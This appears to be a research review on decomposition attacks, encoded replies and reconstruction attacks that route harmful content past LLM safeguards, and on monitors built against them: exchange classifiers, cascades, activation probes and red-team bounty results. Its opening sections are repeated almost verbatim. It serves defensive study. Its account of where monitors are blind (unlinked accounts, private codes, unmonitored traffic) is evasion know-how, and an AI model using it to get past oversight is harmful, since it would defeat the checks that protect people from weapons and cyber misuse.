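# Attacks that route harmful content through a model's own earlier outputs, and how to monitor for them

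## What a monitor sees and where the pieces are put together

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests. Providers typically add a monitor, a separate system that reads the traffic to and from the model and can flag or block it. Both safeguards work best when the harm is visible in a single request or reply. A user can hide the harm by asking for something harmful in pieces, which researchers call a decomposition attack. The model then builds on its earlier replies, or the user saves the answers and combines them at the end.

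Suppose someone wants a company's internal organisation chart, which the company's assistant is not allowed to share. They ask who looks after invoices, which team runs a certain product and who covers for a manager on leave, all questions that a customer or new employee might ask. After a few hundred questions, they can draw most of the chart. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, calls this a mosaic attack and counts it among the harder cases, because every question is legitimate and there isn't even a suspicious chain of tool use to follow.

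Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early description of the attack for language models. They credit Isaac Asimov with a fictional version, in which several robots each do something that looks innocent and together poison a person. They also note that the attack's main practical limit is that the user has to know how the pieces fit together. A model that produced only single letters could spell out any forbidden text, but only for someone who already had the text. Decomposition is therefore most useful to someone who has the plan but lacks the parts, though they add that the model may sometimes supply the plan as well.

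### How a reply becomes input

By default, the model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, explains that to continue a conversation, the developer's program must resend the whole history, including the model's own replies. The model therefore rereads its earlier replies on every call. The program can also insert "earlier" replies that the model never gave, so a monitor needs its own record to tell which replies are real.

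An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either answers the user or outputs a tool call, such as a command to run. If it outputs a tool call, the program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user. A single request could set off hundreds of tool calls. The final message may be only one line, while the real output is the files the agent changed along the way.

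Long runs outgrow the amount of text a model can read at once. Codex then compacts the history, replacing old items with a shorter list that stands in for them, so the model's context no longer holds the full history of the run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps the two separate. It stores every event in a log outside the model's context and only ever adds to that log, while the program can trim or summarise what the model reads. The log therefore contains the agent's trajectory, which is the full ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. A monitor that reads only the model's current context may miss early pieces that are still in the log.

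A session is one conversation or agent run with its own context, and "each new session begins with no memory of what came before," as Anthropic's engineers said, according to VentureBeat. The user does remember earlier sessions, and *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) builds its threat model on this asymmetry. It leaves out products with a memory feature, which carries notes from one session to the next and so gives both the attacker and the monitor a record to inspect.

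### Five views

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by three choices: which part of the record it reads (its view), at which points it gives a judgment (its cadence), and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The view sets a ceiling on the rest, since no scoring rule can use a message that never reaches the monitor. From narrow to wide, the views are:

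- Message: one user message, one reply or one tool call, alone.
- Exchange: a reply together with the input that produced it, which is what exchange classifiers judge.
- Conversation: everything the user and the model have written to each other in one session so far.
- Trajectory: the whole record of an agent's run, so the conversation plus every tool call and result.
- Account: everything the service can tie to one user, across sessions.

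The conversation view is easy to get when the developer's program resends the history, because every request then contains the whole conversation. But it requires much more reading. In a conversation of 50 messages, a monitor that looks at each message once reads 50 messages, while one that rereads everything whenever a new message arrives reads 1,275. Pramod and colleagues calculate that, with messages of similar length, the amount of reading for a cumulative view grows with the square of the number of messages.

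The account view needs storage, a decision about what to remember, and some idea of who the user is. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send all its customers' traffic through one key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, such as a scrambled username, to each request so that OpenAI can trace activity back to one person. The identifier is optional, and without it the "account" that OpenAI can watch may be an entire app.

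### A definition of decomposition

Pramod and colleagues state the attack formally. Let $h$ be a harmful goal and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the requests that the user sends. The requests are a decomposition of $h$ if

$$\{q_1, \dots, q_k\} \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\models$ means "is enough to accomplish". All the requests together achieve the goal, and no single one does. In the benchmark that they build on, $k$ runs from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. Adding unrelated requests between the real ones changes neither condition, so an attacker can pad the sequence freely.

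The same thing in terms of probability shows what a monitor is up against. Write $m_t$ for the message at step $t$. For the message that completes the attack,

$$P(h \mid m_t) \approx 0 \quad \text{but} \quad P(h \mid m_1, \dots, m_t) \to 1.$$

A reader who has only the last message has almost no reason for suspicion. With the whole history, that reader could be nearly certain.

The formula doesn't show whether the attack was worth the trouble. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which introduces a set of 253 harmful agent tasks for testing, adds the condition that the full task must be too hard for a weak model without safeguards.

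## What a monitor sees and where the pieces are put together

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to refuse harmful requests. Providers typically add a monitor, a separate system that reads the traffic to and from the model and can flag or block it. Both safeguards work best when the harm is visible in a single request or reply. A user can hide the harm by splitting the request into pieces. The model then builds on its earlier replies, or the user saves the answers and combines them at the end. Researchers call this a decomposition attack.

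Someone might want a company's internal organisation chart, which the company's assistant is not allowed to share. They ask the assistant who looks after invoices, which team runs a certain product, and who covers for a manager on leave, all questions that any customer or new employee might ask. After a few hundred of these questions, they can draw most of the chart. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, calls this a mosaic attack and counts it among the harder cases, because every question is legitimate and there isn't even a suspicious chain of tool use to follow.

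Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues gave an early description of the attack for language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They credit Isaac Asimov with a fictional version, in which several robots poison a person by each doing something that looks innocent. The main practical limit they identify is that the user has to know how the pieces fit together. A model that only ever produced single letters could spell out any forbidden text, but only for someone who already had the text. Decomposition is most useful to someone who has the plan but lacks the parts, though they add that the model may sometimes supply the plan as well.

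### How a reply becomes input

By default, the model keeps nothing between calls. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's current guide for Claude developers, explains that to continue a conversation, the developer's program resends the whole history, including the model's own replies, followed by the new message. The program can also insert "earlier" replies that the model never gave. A monitor that has to distinguish real replies from invented ones must therefore keep its own record of what the model wrote.

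An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either answers the user or asks for a tool call, such as running a command. The program carries out each tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model writes a message to the user. A single request could set off hundreds of tool calls. The final message may be one short line, while the real output is the files that the agent changed.

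Long runs outgrow the amount of text a model can read at once. Codex then compacts the history by replacing old items with a shorter list, so the model's context no longer holds the full history of the run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a log of every event outside the model's context. The service only ever adds to this log, but the program can trim or summarise what the model reads. The log gives a monitor the agent's trajectory, which is the full ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. If the monitor reads only the model's current context, it may miss the early pieces of an attack.

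A session is one conversation or agent run with its own context. In Anthropic's words, quoted by VentureBeat, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before," but the user remembers earlier sessions. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) bases its threat model on this asymmetry. It excludes products with a memory feature, which carries notes between sessions that both the attacker and the monitor can use.

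### Five views

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by three choices: which part of the record it reads (its view), at which points it gives a judgment (its cadence), and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The view sets a ceiling on the rest, since no scoring rule can use a message that never reaches the monitor. From narrow to wide, the views are:

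- Message: one user message, one reply or one tool call, alone.
- Exchange: a reply together with the input that produced it, which is what exchange classifiers judge.
- Conversation: everything the user and the model have written to each other in one session so far.
- Trajectory: the whole record of an agent's run, so the conversation plus every tool call and result.
- Account: everything the service can tie to one user, across sessions.

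A monitor can easily get the conversation view when the developer's program resends the history, because each request then contains the whole conversation. But rereading the conversation every time a new message arrives adds up. Over 50 messages, a monitor that does this reads 1,275 messages in total, compared with 50 for a monitor that reads each message once. Pramod and colleagues show that, with messages of similar length, the amount of reading for a cumulative view grows with the square of the number of messages.

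Going from there to the account view requires storage, a decision about what to remember, and some idea of who the user is. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send all its customers' traffic through one key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request, such as a scrambled form of the username, so that OpenAI can trace activity back to one person. The identifier is optional, and if a developer leaves it out, the account that OpenAI can monitor may cover all of an app's users.

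### A definition of decomposition

Pramod and colleagues state the attack formally. Let $h$ be a harmful goal and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the requests that the user sends. The requests are a decomposition of $h$ if

$$\{q_1, \dots, q_k\} \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\models$ means "is enough to accomplish". All the requests together achieve the goal, and no single one does. In the attacks that they use for testing, $k$ runs from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. Adding unrelated requests between the real ones changes neither condition, so an attacker can pad the sequence freely.

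Put in terms of probability, with $m_t$ for the message at step $t$, the message that completes an ideal attack satisfies

$$P(h \mid m_t) \approx 0 \quad \text{but} \quad P(h \mid m_1, \dots, m_t) \to 1.$$

A reader who has only the last message has almost no reason for suspicion. With the whole history, that reader could be nearly certain.

The formula doesn't cover whether the attacker gained anything by splitting the task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which presents 253 harmful agent tasks for testing, adds the condition that the full task must be too hard for a weak model without safeguards. Otherwise the attacker could give the weak model the whole task and would have no reason to split it. The paper also checks that the pieces look innocent. An automated decomposer cut each task into six pieces on average, and three guard models (small classifiers that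 label text as safe or unsafe) judged each piece on its own. Each guard labelled about 97% of the pieces benign.

### Where the pieces come back together

Some attacks rejoin the pieces in the model's own context. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through one larger input and has the model reassemble it. Every fragment is in a single message, so even the narrowest view contains the whole request, though the request may be hard to spot. If the pieces arrive over several turns, the monitor needs the conversation view to see them all, and if some arrive as tool results, it needs the trajectory view.

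A lead agent can also hand each piece to a different sub-agent, so that no sub-agent's record contains the goal. Azarafrooz describes the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as spread over many sessions and sub-agents in this way. The lead agent's record does contain the goal, because the lead agent sent every request, and Pramod and colleagues call it the natural place to watch. But the defender can watch it only if they run the lead agent. If an attacker runs it on their own machine, the provider sees only the fragments.

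The attacker assembles the organisation chart outside the system, on paper or in their head. Across sessions, only the account view could hold all the pieces, and only if the attacker keeps to one account. If the attacker uses several accounts and nothing links them, none of the five views contains all the pieces. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the requests that a service can link to each other from the answers that one party can pool. Three strangers with one answer each can produce exactly the same traffic as one person with three accounts.

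Pieces can also come together in files and systems that the agent changes. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) gave coding agents sets of three engineering tickets, one per session. Each ticket looks like routine work, but together the three changes leave a security hole in the codebase. Azarafrooz lists other places where state can build up, including database rows, shared files and job queues. These often don't record which request a value came from. This allows semantic laundering, in which sensitive content passes through summaries, files or tools until nothing marks its origin.

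When all of this happens in one run, the trajectory contains it. When it happens over several runs, the account view might contain it, provided that one account did all the work. Isak and Dressman point out that the damage here is in something the defender controls, so a reviewer can also inspect the finished product and ignore how it was made. A reviewer can't do this when the finished product is a chart in the attacker's notebook.

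Seeing every piece does not guarantee that a monitor will recognize the attack. Steinberg and Gal reran their test with all three tickets in a single session, so the agent could see the full history. They estimate that this closed about half of the gap between the staged tickets and an open request for the same flaw, but the drops they list for individual agents look smaller. OpenAI's GPT 5.3 produced exploitable code 22.6 percentage points less often, and GPT 5.4 only 2.0 points less often, which left it at 59.8%. These results suggest that a longer history is not enough, although a dedicated monitor may do better than a coding agent that is also busy with its own work.

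### Counting hits and false alarms

Comparing views takes a few standard measures, and a real test shows how they work. Isak and Dressman ran a detector that judged each session alone on a balanced set of 336 cases. The harmful ones were attacks spread over several sessions. The harmless ones came from real ChatGPT conversations and from attack attempts that had failed. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

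| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 75 | 93 | 168 |
| Harmless | 3 | 165 | 168 |

The monitor flagged 75 of 168 harmful cases, a recall of 44.6%. It also flagged 3 of 168 harmless cases, a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Of the 78 cases it flagged, 75 were harmful, a precision of 96.2%. The high precision does not reflect how many attacks the monitor missed, which was more than half.

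Precision also depends on how common misuse is, which the people who build a test choose. If the same detector kept its recall and false-positive rate on 100,000 cases, of which 100 were harmful, it would flag about 45 of the harmful cases and nearly 1,800 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 96.2% to about 2.4%, though the exact figure is unreliable because it is based on only three false alarms in the original test. Pramod and colleagues therefore cap the false-positive rate at 10% and then measure how much recall a monitor can reach.

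Flag rates per message differ from flag rates per conversation, and papers report both. The guards that Kothamasu and colleagues used flagged about 3% of the pieces. If those flags fell at random, about 17% of six-piece attacks would contain at least one. On the same assumption, a guard that flagged 3% of ordinary messages would interrupt about 17% of harmless six-message conversations.

Most monitors give a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On decomposition attacks, Pramod and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.904 for a monitor that read only the agent's current message and 0.960 for one that read everything up to that point. At a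 10% false-positive rate, this seemingly modest difference meant that recall rose from 78.4% to 95.6%, and the share of attacks missed fell from about 22% to about 4%.

The narrow monitor did surprisingly well, since the definition above implies that it should have seen almost no evidence of harm. This is probably partly because the agent in many of these test runs takes an openly harmful step well before the final request, so the individual pieces look more harmful than the definition allows. A monitor that sees only one message should do worse than 78.4% against an attacker who splits the work more carefully.

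## Encoded and disguised replies: judging output together with input

Suppose the person who wants the organisation chart gives up on small questions and instead asks the assistant to describe a garden, with a plant for each manager and a flower bed for each team. A monitor that reads only the reply will see a description of a garden, but one that also reads the request can use its list of which plant stands for which manager to recognise the chart. Researchers call this kind of disguise output obfuscation.

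The attacker's open request for the chart now reveals the attack. To hide it, the attacker may add a reconstruction attack, which scatters the request in fragments through a longer input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes fragmented requests and disguised replies as ways around Anthropic's earlier monitors, which checked inputs and outputs separately. The input check missed the fragmented requests, and the output check missed the disguised replies.

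### Where the code is set

Cunningham and colleagues note that a monitor can read many disguises from the reply alone. A standard encoding, for example, follows a published rule, so anyone who recognises it can reverse it. A private code that the user and the model settle on during the conversation is harder to undo, because without it the reply looks meaningless or, worse for the monitor, harmless.

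But a model can write in a private code only if the key is in its context or it learned the code in training. The key may be in the user's instructions, in a file the model has opened, or in one of the model's own earlier replies if the user asked it to invent the code. A monitor that receives the same context also has the key. A monitor that receives only the latest question and answer will miss a key from ten messages earlier, so an exchange classifier needs the whole input, including the history that the developer's program resends. If the model learned the code in training, for example because a customer fine-tuned it on coded examples, no message contains the key.

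Even with the key, a monitor may fail to decode a reply. The monitor is usually smaller than the model it guards because it has to read a lot of traffic with little compute, and a code that the large model follows easily may be too hard for the small one. Glukhov and colleagues proved that no output filter can rule out every such code. The practical questions are how much work it takes to find a code that gets through and how good the answers are in that code.

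### What a disguise costs the attacker

Models get worse at a problem when they also have to decode the question and encode the answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model reasoned through each question before answering. It got 74.2% right without disguise, 32.3% under one attack that combined a scattered request with a disguised reply, and 49% under another.

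The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The undisguised model scored 49 points above guessing. One attack cut that lead to 7 points, a loss of about 85%, and the other cut it to 24 points, a loss of about half.

The average of the two scores, about 41%, is little use for judging the risk, because an attacker will use the best attack they can find. The 17-point gap between them is more informative, because it shows that the loss in performance depends on the details of the attack, even within the same family. Someone who keeps trying variations may find one that reduces performance less, which also worries Cunningham and colleagues. Their figures also leave out an important case, disguises that depend on the input for their meaning. Swapping a few words probably reduces a model's performance less than writing everything in cipher, but they did not measure this.

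How much protection the loss of ability gives depends on the attacker's goal. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. Such a person can't tell wrong answers from right ones, so frequent errors would be a serious obstacle. The company therefore worries most about attacks that work across the whole subject and preserve the model's abilities. It says that most of the jailbreaks it has learned of seem to degrade the model, though it bases this on limited testing. It is less confident in its safeguards if a single session could give an attacker enough help.

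Anthropic has since used the same idea in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale combines how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that gives the attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide gets the lowest grade, even if it works on many tasks.

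### From two classifiers to one

The monitors that these attacks defeated date from early 2025. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce, and had Claude generate example requests and replies from it. Anthropic then used these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

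Anthropic then invited the public to break the system. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. One team found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful queries in a domain. Theirs worked on all eight questions. Ciphers and harmless stand-ins for sensitive words were among the most successful techniques.

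Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes universal jailbreaks found by government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). One of these encoded the harmful conversation, and others broke harmful text into innocent-looking fragments. Anthropic responded to the encoded attack by redesigning its safeguards, because a patch for one code would not have stopped attacks using other codes.

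The main change in the redesign that Cunningham and colleagues describe is the exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Then, every few tokens (words or parts of words) as the model writes its reply, the classifier judges the reply so far together with everything that came before, and it can stop the reply partway through. The system stores its work on the prompt so the classifier doesn't have to repeat it for each new batch of tokens.

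The classifier can detect obfuscated output more easily when it sees the prompt, which contains the key for decoding the reply. Seeing the start of the reply also helps it detect reconstruction attacks. In these attacks, fragments of harmful content may look innocent in the prompt, but the model often begins its reply by reassembling them, in forms that resemble ciphers the classifier can already detect.

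Instead of training a new model, the team gave their existing input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, the reply as well as the input. Comparing this exchange classifier with the older system doesn't fully isolate the effect of the added context, because the older system used a smaller, less capable model to classify outputs. The larger model also meant that the exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run.

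### Cascades and probes

Most users never ask about weapons, so a large classifier that checks every exchange uses most of its compute on harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues first reduced this compute with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a second classifier roughly three times its size. Because only the larger classifier can block a reply, the operator can set the smaller one's threshold low without annoying users with false alarms. Along with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced the compute needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

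In a cascade, the large classifier only processes exchanges that the small one flags, so the recall of the whole system can't exceed that of its first stage. The team therefore chose a threshold at which the small classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks in their earlier red-teaming data (red-teamers attack a system to test it). The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the total cost, because it processes ten times as many exchanges as the large one at a third of the cost per exchange.

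The next step was to replace the small classifier with something almost free. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers at token $t$, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. A high score $z_t$ means the exchange is probably harmful. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication by $W$. In the paper's example, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, or about 20,000 times as many.

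Probes may also suit disguised requests particularly well. The model has to work out what a scattered request means to answer it, and that meaning may be detectable in the activations even when the text is hard to read. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that these internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's output. That is plausible, but the experiments on probes did not test it directly.

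A probe that scores every token will sometimes react to a single odd one. To prevent this, the team averaged the score over a window of 16 tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

In use, they replaced the window with a running average that favours recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

The labels caused another difficulty. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a judgment at every token. Two exchanges might open with the same innocent paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would then pull the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the innocent paragraph. To avoid this, the team weighted the error at each token by

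$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. A token with a smoothed score of 4 counts nearly 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can score the innocent opening low at almost no penalty, provided that it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting makes one confident false alarm very costly. This is appropriate, since a single flag is enough to cut off a reply.

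The attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4% on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work the team had kept out of training. That was better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as good as the large one, but the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the large classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The probe and the large classifier probably made different mistakes because they ranked the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did. However, these were old attacks that nobody had designed to fool the probe.

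The final system puts the parts together. The probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the score that decides whether to block is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic tested each version with a bounty programme that paid up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the round. Participants had to find one strategy that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers score at least half as well as the unguarded model's on at least six of the eight questions.

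| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

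The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but it rests on two events. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries sent to these two systems, or 24.5%. If both were equally hard to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 24.5% chance of falling on the exchange classifier, and the expected number there would be 3.7. The probability of two or fewer is

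$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k} \approx 0.25.$$

So luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The same calculation for the final system against the separate classifiers gives about 15%. Pooling the three systems that judge whole exchanges gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the probability of so few by luck falls to about 4.5%. That is better evidence of an improvement, but the three systems are different, and pooling them after seeing the results biases the comparison in their favour. The calculation also treats vulnerabilities as independent, but one red-teamer could find several with the same idea.

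The conditions also changed between rounds. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the cascade and the final system, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and shifted more of the reward to attacks that answered all eight. The samples probably made the attackers more effective. The new rewards may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that answered only six questions, which still count as high-risk. It is unclear which effect was larger.

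Discovery times are equally weak evidence. By the red-teamers' own estimates, the four attacks that got all eight answers past the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues also report that the final system's single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and that the first vulnerability in every other system was found sooner. The exchange classifier's other vulnerability must therefore have taken no more than 30 hours, so 100 hours isn't typical even of that system. The average for the cascade was 33 hours.

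Nobody in the bounty programme got all eight answers from the cascade or from the final system, which faced about 1,736 hours of attempts. This is weak evidence that either system is robust, because a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had missed them in 569,000 queries, and the final system received only about a third as many.

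The figures for computing power are much firmer. The final system needs about one fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that using it to guard Claude Opus 4 adds roughly 1% to the computing required. In December 2025, the team ran the system in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of early 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the team's own rebuilt version of the older system, which refused 0.073%. The cascade refused slightly less than the final system. These percentages include correct refusals, and the share that are mistakes depends on how rare misuse is.

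### Results since January 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI announced a fully automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks using only feedback on whether the monitor blocks each input. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. It weakens safety estimates based on hours of human effort, because a program can keep trying as long as someone pays for the queries and the provider doesn't close the account.

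According to Anthropic's risk report from the same month, the company knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, when it launched its upgraded classifiers. Red-teamers had found some privately, though. These took longer to fix than the company had hoped, and one fix was still under way.

By June, Anthropic had extended the design to cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model for general release, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier that provides a second check, with training data weighted towards long agent runs. UK AISI's testers got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious agent task, but not reliably a whole long task. These were interim results from a short test, and work on the attack was continuing when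 the model was released.

A public bounty brought in about 100,000 attempts against very similar safeguards on another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that worked on individual, fairly simple tasks. They couldn't automate their attempts or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, but real attackers may be able to do both.

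Anthropic's automated red-teamer is a better guide to such attackers. It is an agent that can spend up to 400 turns on a task, go back when the monitor blocks it, and split the task into smaller pieces. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 73% for Opus 4.7 and 57% for Opus 4.8 with their usual safeguards. The testing company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. It found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. This suggests that a monitor built for disguised replies can also catch some split tasks, as long as the pieces remain in the text it checks.

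The protection also affects ordinary users, because Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless security work to leave what it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch but more than Claude Opus 5 has. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe class of its grading scale. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

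None of these tests covers traffic that bypasses the monitor. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biological classifiers did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Software bugs can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks no matter how good the classifier was, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

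An exchange classifier also has less to work with when nothing is disguised. The monitor can find the key to the garden description in the input, but in a decomposition attack, every question and answer may mean exactly what it appears to mean. A question about who covers for a manager on leave, for example, has no hidden meaning to decode. In its February report, Anthropic considers it unlikely that someone could get significant help with a weapon through seemingly harmless questions, because it designed the classifiers to limit such tactics. The bounty results don't test this claim, since participants had to get answers to openly harmful questions.

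## What no filter can guarantee

When an attacker finds a code that an exchange classifier misses, the provider can train the classifier on it, and the next attacker can look for another. Two groups of researchers have proved that in several settings no filter, meaning a monitor that blocks what it flags, can end this cycle by stopping every harmful exchange. How much these proofs matter for a working monitor depends on their assumptions.

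### Programs

A user can ask a model for a program, and whether the program is harmful depends on what it does when run. Glukhov and colleagues connect this to Rice's theorem from 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it does harm. Take any program and add a last step that deletes the user's files. The new program does harm only if the original finishes. A perfect checker for harm could therefore work out whether any given program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do.

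Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. On a real machine, a checker could run the program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it loops forever. But even one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible states, so this method is impractical in general. The theorem also covers only checkers that are always right. A monitor that blocks every program it can't analyse will let no harmful program through, but it will also block many harmless ones.

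### Everything or nothing

Glukhov and colleagues have a second result, which holds even for texts of limited length. It concerns a monitor that reads only replies. They start from the principle that if a text is forbidden, a coded version should be forbidden too whenever the user can decode it, since the user ends up with the same information. Let $A$ be the set of allowed texts, and let $g$ be a recoding that the user can reverse. Then

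$$y \notin A \;\Rightarrow\; g(y) \notin A.$$

They also assume that the model can apply any recoding accurately and that the monitor can't tell which recoding, if any, the user has in mind. Therefore, $A$ contains either every text or none.

To see why, suppose that $a$ is allowed and $b$ is forbidden. One possible recoding swaps $a$ and $b$ and leaves every other text unchanged. If the user has asked for that recoding, a reply that reads $a$ encodes $b$, so the monitor has to forbid $a$ as well, which contradicts the assumption.

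Four sentences are enough to show this. Two are about a garden, and two give away part of the organisation chart:

| Text | Status | Text after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The roses are in bloom | Allowed | Dana reports to Omar |
| The tulips need water | Allowed | Omar reports to Dana |
| Dana reports to Omar | Forbidden | The roses are in bloom |
| Omar reports to Dana | Forbidden | The tulips need water |

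If a user has agreed on this swap with the model, reading that the roses are in bloom tells them that Dana reports to Omar. The monitor must therefore block the sentence about roses and, for the same reason, the one about tulips, which leaves nothing allowed. If it allowed the sentence about roses, it would also have to allow the one about Dana, as well as the one about Omar, because another recoding pairs the Omar sentence with the roses sentence.

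There are 24 ways to recode four texts one to one. Whichever sentence the monitor sees, 12 of the 24 recodings trace it back to a forbidden original. If the user picked a recoding at random, the reply alone would carry no information about which original the model had encoded.

But the proof treats a sentence as forbidden if anyone might be using it as code, whereas a real monitor can judge by what is likely. Almost everyone who receives a sentence about roses has asked about roses. The theorem shows that a useful monitor that sees only the replies must sometimes make mistakes, but it doesn't give an error rate.

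Current models don't fully meet the assumption about accuracy, since Cunningham and colleagues measured that they lose ability when they work in encoded text. An agent could avoid much of this loss by writing its answer in plain text and having a program encode it, but the plain text would then be in the trajectory, where a monitor could read it.

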